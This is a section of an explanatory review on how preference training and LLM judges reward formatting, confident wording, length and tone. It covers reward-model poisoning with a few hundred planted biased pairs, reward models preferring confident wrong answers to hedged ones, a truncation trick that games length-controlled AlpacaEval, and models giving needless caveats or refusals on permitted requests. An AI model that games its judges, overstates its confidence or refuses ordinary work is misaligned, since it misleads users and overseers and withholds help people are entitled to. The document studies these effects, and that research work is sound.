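| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% |
| Links | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% |
| Emoji | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% |

The Arena figures imply that answers with bold text beat answers without it at least 63% of the time. For GPT-4, the minimum is 72%.

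Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically has stronger preferences than people do, and that it likes emoji and links while people don't. GPT-4's preference for bold is clearly stronger, but the gap for exclamation marks is larger among people. People do, however, lean very slightly towards emoji and links.

These counts can't show that formatting influenced anyone's preference. Preferred Arena answers were also 20% longer, and stronger models may format more. On AlpacaEval, one answer in every comparison comes from the same GPT-4 baseline, so if that baseline usually won, most preferred answers would have its formatting.

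A controlled test gives better evidence about the automated judges. Zhang and colleagues collected answers that contained a pattern, removed only that pattern, and asked GPT-4 and six open models to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per pattern. The table shows how often each model preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win. An unbiased judge would score about 50%.

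| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation | Links | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 94% | 71% | 64% | 85% | 48% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% | 29% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% | 60% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 31% |
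| Zephyr | 38% | 50% | 27% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

Six of the seven strongly preferred bold text, but they disagreed about almost everything else. The list figures for GPT-4 and Zephyr are uncertain because the paper's detailed results imply different values, 71% for GPT-4 and 82% for Zephyr. GPT-4 called about half of the list pairs ties and nearly always chose the list in the rest.

A small imbalance in FsfairX's training labels became a near-certain preference for bold text. Bold appeared in 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of rejected ones, yet the model chose answers with bold 96% of the time. Emoji were slightly rarer in preferred answers, and the model rejected answers with emoji 85% of the time. Zephyr doesn't fit this pattern, although Zhang and colleagues say it does. It favored exclamation marks even though they were rarer in the preferred answers in its training data.

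Formatting can also outweigh a difference in content. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 ranked a plain answer below a competing one, but ranked it higher once it had bold text or a list. In one example, which asked for the length of a building's shadow, both answers gave 148.51 meters, and the competing answer was only slightly more rigorous. Two selected examples can't show how often this happens.

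### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how little biased data is enough to bias a reward model. They started from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted every example that contained the pattern they were testing. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected one was the same text without it.

| Planted share of the data | Reward model prefers bold | Reward model prefers lists |
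|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500.

The result is less surprising in light of what the other 99% contained. Suppose the reward includes a term $w\,b(y)$, where $b(y)$ is 1 if the answer has bold text and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to $w$ is

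$$-\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[b(y_{\text{preferred}}) - b(y_{\text{rejected}})\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. For a pair with no bold text, the bracket is zero, so the pair has no direct effect on $w$. All the planted pairs push $w$ upward, and since the researchers had deleted every other example with bold, nothing pushes back. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 500 pairs could overturn thousands of contrary ones. It does show that for a rare pattern, a small number of consistent labels can settle the reward model's preference.

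### From reward model to policy

Zhang and colleagues next used a reward model with both planted biases (0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs) to select answers or train a model. Best-of-$n$ sampling had a moderate effect on answers from Llama-3-8B-it, which already used a lot of formatting. As $n$ grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

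For training, they chose an SFT model that almost never used bold. They compared ordinary DPO on 60,000 prompts with iterative DPO, which split the same prompts into three rounds. They also trained a policy with PPO.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Length-controlled win rate | Math (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
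| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

Iterative DPO made bold text about 70 times as common, while math and coding scores barely changed. The length-controlled win rate tripled, but that metric doesn't correct for formatting, so some of the gain may come from the bold text and lists.

Repeated rounds matter so much because of how the answers are sampled. For each prompt, the researchers drew five answers and trained on the best and worst. If 0.4% of answers have bold text, only about 2% of prompts will produce at least one such answer among the five, so the reward model can seldom favor one. After one round, the policy used bold in 4% of its answers, and at that rate nearly a fifth of prompts will produce at least one.

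This growth can also happen without the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured a model from an earlier project by some of the same researchers. It had started from the same SFT model and gone through iterative DPO with a reward model trained on ordinary preference data, and it used bold text in 41.5% of its answers.

A reward model can be accurate without preferring formatted responses. Without correction, Zhang and colleagues' reward model chose responses with bold text 89.0% of the time and responses with lists 92.5% of the time. Deleting all training pairs that contained either brought both figures close to 50%, but it removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A better method gave the reward model two outputs, and trained one to track formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it. This reduced the preferences to 50.5% for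 bold text and 53.0% for lists, with an accuracy of 72.8%.

### Whether readers want the formatting

Human readers may like markdown for good reasons, so Soumik compared the preferences of people and models on 30 pairs of answers that had the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Two people chose markdown in 57% of their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3-70B 73%. GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human figure.

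Two people are a very weak sample, and one of them was Soumik, who knew the study's purpose. He excluded a third person who had picked the first answer every time. The remaining two chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik's 13-point margin of error accounts only for the number of verdicts, not for how much other readers might differ. One more person who chose markdown 90% of the time would have raised the average to 68%. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' larger test, people chose structured answers about as often as reward models did.

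The five judges' preference for markdown depended heavily on the topic. On Soumik's scale from −1 to +1, it averaged 0.76 for factual questions, 0.71 for math, 0.57 for coding and 0.06 for creative writing. He suggests that the judges may be responding to a real advantage of markdown in technical answers. That is plausible, but he didn't break down the human verdicts by topic, and each topic had only ten questions.

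Lists probably help when readers need to find their place. A cook can return to step four of a recipe, and someone comparing three phones can look down a column of prices. Headers help in a similar way in long documents that people don't read from start to finish.

Lists work less well for reasoning, because much of the meaning is in the links between the points. For example, the sentence "Cool the egg at once, because the hot white goes on cooking the yolk, unless you are going to eat it immediately" could be split into three bullets that give an instruction to cool the egg, a fact about the white and a remark about eating immediately. The reader then has to work out that the second is the reason for the first and the third is an exception to it. Bullets also give every point the same visual weight, so a decisive objection can look no more important than a minor one. These experiments tested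 only which answer readers or a model preferred, not whether formatting changed what readers understood.

### Overused words and phrases

A word can spread the same way bold text does if raters or reward models slightly favor answers that contain it. The best-known case is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. It was one of 21 words that had become much more common without an obvious explanation and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than human scientists did.

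They then asked people in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. Some may have already learned to associate the word with chatbots.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked more directly for the effect of preference training by having two versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue 9,853 abstracts. The Instruct version had gone through preference training and the Base version had not. "Nuanced" was more than 80 times as common in the Instruct version's output as in the Base version's, and "underscore" was about 29 times as common.

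Juzek and Ward next generated many abstracts from the same keywords and paired those containing the most of the Instruct model's favored words with those containing the fewest. Participants, mostly from African countries, preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, and each participant rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but its reported p-value tests whether the preference rate differs from zero instead of from 50%. The model's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance could explain the difference.

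Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the increase by itself. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.10 points. With $\beta = 0.05$, as in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization models, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of a word-rich answer by about seven. The use of "nuanced" increased far more than that, though participants chose the word-rich version less often (46.6%) when it contained "nuanced". A reward model could have exaggerated the raters' preference, or the words could have come from another stage of training.

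Supervised fine-tuning is one possible cause of the overuse, since the Instruct model also went through it. If the example answers contain "nuanced", perhaps because an older chatbot wrote some of them, the model will learn to imitate it without any preference labels. Juzek and Ward consider this unlikely but can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. They also found that the overused words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. This suggests that pretraining isn't the whole explanation, although they didn't have ChatGPT's training data.

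Another theory is that "delve" came from raters who speak a variety of English in which it is common, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of texts from different varieties. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) also reports that models overuse words for ideas such as emphasis and importance in several languages, which a quirk of one variety of English wouldn't easily explain.

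Pretraining may matter more for em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that they are a remnant of markdown, which is common in training text, and reports that base models already tend to use them before RLHF. Usage varied widely between finished models, from none in Llama to 9.1 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1, which suggests that later training also has a large effect. Preference training can strengthen or suppress a habit that a model learned in pretraining.

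The evidence on phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y" is thinner. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says RLHF is probably the decisive cause, but that this is an inference. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) conjectures that the phrase is a side effect of training on preference pairs. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the same construction in Mandarin, describes two sports answers for which an LLM judge preferred the original wording in every judgment except one, which was a tie. In one answer, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, the phrase rejected a view nobody had put forward. The study also outlines an experiment that could settle the question by keeping the SFT model and prompts fixed, editing the phrase in or out of the preference pairs, and training several times.

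### Written rules

Developers can also tell a model how to format its answers through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In the system prompt it published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic told the model to avoid lists in casual conversation and to write reports and explanations in prose, without bullet points or numbered lists unless the user asked for them.

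A rule like this takes effect without retraining, but it leaves in place the learned habit, which can conflict with the rule. Freeburg found that some models kept using em dashes even when explicitly told not to. A general rule can also remove useful formatting. Instructions for resetting a router, for example, are easier to follow as numbered steps, even when the user hasn't asked for a list.

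## Hedging, disclaimers and stock caveats

A cautious answer about how long to boil an egg can take several forms. "Six minutes for a hen's egg, but I'm not sure about a duck egg, so open one and check" expresses real uncertainty and tells the reader which part may be wrong. "I'm not a dietitian, so consult a professional before eating undercooked eggs" is a stock disclaimer that could accompany any boiling time, right or wrong. "The ideal time depends on the egg, the pan and your taste" is vague, and it can't be wrong because it gives no time.

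These forms have different causes, so they needn't become more or less common together. Answers that express doubt tend to get lower preference scores. Harmlessness labels probably favor warnings, since a rater choosing the less harmful of two answers about chest pain has a reason to pick the one that mentions a doctor. A company's written policy may also require a disclaimer whether or not raters like it. Vague answers are attractive because a rater looking for errors will find none, although Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness.

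### "I'm not entirely sure"

Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models treat a hedge. They took about 27,000 questions from four benchmarks in math, trivia and general knowledge, and wrote each answer in two ways: "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should score the answers in this order:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

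The table averages each model's results over the four benchmarks. The last column shows how much less often the model picked the right answer over an unhedged wrong one after a hedge was added to the right answer.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to plain wrong one | Prefers hedged right answer to plain wrong one | Accuracy lost to the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
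| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

Overall, all five models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The only exception on any individual benchmark was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which chose the hedged version 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of trivia questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. DeBERTa, a model from 2023, lost the least, but only because it already could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

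Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version almost as often on questions it got wrong (87% to 100% of the time, depending on the benchmark) as on questions it got right (93% to 100%). Penalizing a hedge might be reasonable when a reward model can answer the question itself, but that reason doesn't apply to the questions it got wrong.

The penalty also seems largely separate from the models' judgment of quality. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction in each model's internal activations that distinguished hedged from plain answers, the loss of accuracy shrank to less than 2 points in every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed the same.

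### Whether the ordering is reasonable

The ordering is sensible for questions with a known answer, where hedging a right answer only makes the reader doubt something true. It fits less well when the outcome itself is uncertain. When a doctor says that a treatment will probably work, "probably" is part of the right answer.

It also ranks answers by how they turned out, while a model has to decide whether to hedge before it knows if it is right. Suppose the model has a chance $p$ of being right. A hedge costs it $A$ points of reward if the answer is right and saves it $B$ points if the answer is wrong. Hedging pays on average when

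$$(1-p)\,B > p\,A, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{B}{A+B}$$

If $A$ and $B$ are equal, the model should hedge whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If $B$ is nine times $A$ because a confident error is very harmful, the model should hedge whenever its chance of being right is below 90%. The ordering requires only that neither $A$ nor $B$ is negative, so a model could satisfy it while hedging constantly or hardly ever.

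If a reward model scores unhedged wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, $B$ is negative. A policy trained on those scores then loses reward by hedging at any value of $p$, even when its answer is almost certainly wrong.

### Where the penalty comes from

Human raters may have a mild version of the same preference. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for expressions of uncertainty, such as "I think it's", and of certainty, such as "I'm sure". Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. The raters therefore chose plain statements slightly more often than statements with either kind of expression.

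The counts can't establish the human bias against uncertainty that Zhou and colleagues see in them. In their own tests of language models, answers that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. Raters may therefore have rejected more hedged answers simply because more of them were wrong. Hosking and colleagues provide better evidence that tone matters. Their raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though those answers contained the most errors.

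The reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference for plain statements. When Zhou and colleagues used it to score replies to questions about national capitals, plain statements averaged 4.03 points, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and uncertain replies corresponds to a 99.7% chance of preferring the plain one. Fein and colleagues tested the same DeBERTa model two years later. On questions it got right, it chose the plain version of the right answer only 64% to 79% of the time, so the size of the penalty for uncertainty depends heavily on the questions and wording.

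Reward models also favor answers that state high numerical confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to answers from RewardBench. When two answers differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad.

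Leng and colleagues asked language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on commonsense questions, before and after preference training. The SFT models gave ratings across much of the scale, while the versions trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ratings.

One of their remedies changes how PPO calculates the reward. It scores the answer without its stated confidence, giving $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With confidence $s$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

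$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points. If it scores one point below average, stating the same confidence subtracts 0.8 points. This method reduced the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy while keeping accuracy about the same. But it treats a high score as a sign of correctness, so a fluent wrong answer that the reward model scores above average still gets a higher reward for stating high confidence.

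Reinforcement learning does not always make models overconfident. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model became overconfident when rewarded only for correct math answers. It was well calibrated when the reward was based on the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. A length penalty can add to overconfidence because hedges take extra words.

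### Medical disclaimers

Disclaimers have become much rarer in medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 questions that patients search for online, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. In early 2025 they put each question three times to models released between 2022 and 2025, and counted the answers with a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

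The average rate was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Each year's average covers a different set of models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and most of the 2024 figure seems to come from one Google model. But the rate also fell within each company whose models can be compared over time.

| Company | Earlier models | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3%, GPT-4 16.5% | GPT-4.5 0% |
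| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta 6% | Grok 3 0% |

The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, because it doesn't state the model's limitations. The decline in disclaimers therefore doesn't show that models stopped giving this advice, which may matter more to patients than being told that a chatbot has no medical license.

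Sharma and colleagues also had models interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. Even if the other three 2025 models had added none, an equal-weighted average over the four would be about 10%.

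Disclaimers were sometimes more common in more serious cases. GPT-4 Turbo included them in its responses to 34% of mammograms overall and 52% of those most suggestive of cancer. The pattern in written answers is harder to defend, since GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 81% of answers on mental health, but in 14% on emergencies and 0.3% on medication safety.

### What a caveat costs and buys

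A hedge helps readers if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game in which a fictional assistant called Marvin answered questions about obscure capital cities. Players could rely on Marvin's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up later for no points. Half of the answers were wrong, so always relying on Marvin would earn nothing.

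When Marvin sounded sure only of right answers and unsure only of wrong ones, players chose correctly 97% of the time. In another version, he was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Players' accuracy was 76% in those rounds and recovered only to 86% in the next 30, although Marvin's hedges were reliable again. In a third version, he hedged five right answers. Accuracy was lower at first, at 66%, but then rose to 98%.

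Needless hedges led players to pass up right answers, but false confidence did more lasting damage. Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers excluded the worst-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying.

A model that leaves out its doubts also sounds confident to readers, even if it never says it is certain. In a separate test without feedback, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that began with a phrase like "I'm certain".

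A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, though it may still remind them to check. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in all medical answers but didn't test whether readers act on them. They also recommend adapting the disclaimer to the seriousness of the case, which would make it more informative.

### Written rules on caveats

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, sets different rules for uncertainty and disclaimers (OpenAI, 2025). A model should express uncertainty when the uncertainty would, or should, change what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high. The document ranks outcomes much as Fein and colleagues do, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong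 answer.

By this standard, hedging an answer the model can reliably give is a small fault. In one example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", which is widely available online. Giving the right hash after "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor issue, while giving any wrong hash is a violation.

On legal, medical and financial topics, the Model Spec calls for a concise disclaimer or a recommendation to see a professional, but the answer must still be helpful. If a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, a reply that only disclaims expertise and lists general considerations violates the spec. In another example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. The approved answer explains the likely cause and advises seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. This caveat is useful because it tells the user when to see a doctor.

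### Too much caution or too little

Models can hedge too little in one domain and too much in another. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models multiple-choice questions in 2023, only about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or uncertainty unless the prompt encouraged it. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong. Those models are old, but Fein and colleagues' results show that recent reward models still discourage hedging on this kind of question.

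On sensitive topics, people often complain instead that models are too cautious. OpenAI's March 2026 release announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, acknowledges feedback that the previous model could be overly cautious or preachy, and promises fewer needless caveats. In one example, a user asks for help calculating trajectories for long-distance archery. The older model first explains at length that it can't help anyone hit a real target, then gives the physics. The newer one starts with the information it needs for the calculation.

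OpenAI chose these examples itself and gives no figures for how often either model adds a caveat. VentureBeat reported that the new model's safety card showed regressions on self-harm and sexual content, but the release changed many things at once, so the reduction in caveats may not have caused them.

### How much preference training explains

The evidence that preference training causes overconfidence is fairly good. Leng and colleagues compared PPO-trained models with the SFT models they came from and found that PPO made the models' stated confidence less accurate. Zhou and colleagues found a similar change in the GPT-3 family, where the base and SFT models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty and the RLHF model did the reverse.

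The cause of the decline in disclaimers is much less clear. Raters may have preferred answers without them, but developers may have removed them from the example answers used in fine-tuning or changed the rules. ChatGPT's interface carries a general reminder to check important facts, so OpenAI has less reason to repeat it in every answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the cause because companies don't publish these details.

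Written policy can also lead to caveats through preference training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. If raters follow such a framework when they compare answers, preference training will teach the model to add the caveats the framework requires, even if the raters themselves would have preferred the answers without them.

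## Evaluation that controls for length and style

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing an instruction about length could move a model's score on AlpacaEval by more than 40 percentage points. The model tested was the version of GPT-4 Turbo that also served as the benchmark's baseline, so its win rate with no extra instruction was 50%. Instructing it to answer with as much detail as possible raised the win rate to 64.3%, while instructing it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information lowered it to 22.9%.

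AlpacaEval's developers knew that its judge favored longer answers, but they didn't correct for this because people had shown similar biases in their data. They had built the benchmark to help develop one model, Alpaca. Once it became a public leaderboard, other developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier, and Dubois and colleagues doubt that human raters would have been as easy to fool this way.

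### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Their correction produces the length-controlled win rates that many of the DPO and PPO experiments report. To estimate how a model would do at the baseline's length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a question $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the regression is

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{question}}\Big)$$

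The model term is the Bradley–Terry formula again: a difference in strength that is the same for every question.

The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation $s$ of such differences, then applies tanh. Because tanh flattens out towards 1 or −1, each additional sentence counts for less as the difference grows. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on model $m$.

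In the question term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the question for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values measure how much that difficulty affects each model. For example, a baseline might be much better at coding than at other tasks. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all 805 questions with the length term removed. Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.8 and the question term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1) = 0.61$. The sum is then 0.21, which gives a raw win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%. An answer three standard deviations longer than the baseline's would raise the raw win rate only to 60%.

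The regression estimates $\phi_m$ by comparing questions on which the model wrote more than the baseline with questions on which it wrote less. If a model's answers are always much longer, there is little basis for that comparison, so its score at equal length is an extrapolation. AdapAlpaca, an alternative method, avoids this by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and if one model beats another 70% of the time, the other wins 30%. The researchers fit the correction separately for each model, so adding a new one to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

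### How well the correction works

The table shows how win rates changed with the instruction about length. Each cell gives the raw win rate, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

| Model | Asked to be concise | No extra instruction | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9% / 41.9% | 50.0% / 50.0% | 64.3% / 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% / 23.0% | 18.3% / 23.7% | 24.6% / 23.2% |
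| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% / 21.6% | 15.8% / 30.2% | 23.2% / 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% / 18.2% | 15.7% / 25.3% | 24.4% / 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% / 15.8% | 9.2% / 19.3% | 12.8% / 22.0% |

The correction removes nearly all the variation for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but much less for the others. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 still wins 1.6 times as often when told to be detailed as when told to be concise, compared with 2.5 times before the correction. Claude 2.1, when asked for detail, still rises to match that version of GPT-4 at its usual length. Some of the remaining difference may be justified, since a detailed answer can contain useful information that a concise one omits.

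On the leaderboard, models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. An open model from Snorkel, trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues consider such losses consistent with open models exploiting the judge's length bias, but they didn't test whether developers did this on purpose.

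The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.07). Arena voters also lean toward longer answers, and the site had not yet corrected for that. So the better match suggests that GPT-4 favored length more than the voters did, but it can't show that the corrected score is free of length bias.

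The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could keep only the answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, then cut the rest to a few characters. The truncated answers lose, but the regression attributes their losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%.

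To prevent this, they added a weak penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. The penalty lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A simpler correction, dividing the win rate by a function of the difference in length, inflated the score by only 3.6 points. But it was more sensitive to instructions about length and correlated slightly less with Chatbot Arena (0.96).

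### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked higher, and Claude lower, than users' comments about them suggested. It controlled for length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists.

For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their sum:

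$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens get a value of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens get 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalized these values to make the features comparable and added them to the Bradley–Terry regression:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{headers}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{bold}}\big)$$

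Here each $z$ is a normalized feature, and $\beta$ is a model's strength with style held equal. All the models share the same four style coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model. LMSYS estimated the style coefficients with all four features in the regression, and again with only some of the features.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
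|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalized features are measured in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer wins 56% of the time, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins 51% of the time.

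Lists appear to matter more than three times as much when the regression omits length, probably because long answers tend to have more lists. When the regression includes length, voters seem to care little about formatting. By contrast, GPT-4 Turbo strongly favored bold text in Zhang and colleagues' test, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

Even so, the correction changed many ranks. The table shows each model's rank before and after style control, for all prompts and for a subset of hard prompts.

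| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, which had tied with much larger models, fell well behind them. LMSYS also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but the model's overall rank didn't change. Ranks can exaggerate the effect of style because many models were tied or nearly tied, so a small change in score could move a model several places.

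### Tone and emoji

Voters may also respond to enthusiasm, which the first version of style control didn't measure. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji count and tone to the controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers by tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive.

Emoji had almost no effect once the regression included the other features (a coefficient of −0.004). Very positive answers had a small advantage (0.029), while neutral (−0.026) and negative (−0.043) answers had a disadvantage. Length was again by far the strongest feature (0.238).

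In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This probably overstates the effect of tone, because these win rates aren't adjusted for model strength or answer length. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and rewarded the chatbots that complied.

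The coefficient for "negative" is harder to interpret because the label included slightly dismissive answers, so a curt refusal could count as negative. Voters who rejected such an answer may have disliked getting no help more than they disliked the tone.

With all the controls applied, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Chen and colleagues attribute the shifts to these models' expressive or subdued styles, but these controls also include length and formatting.

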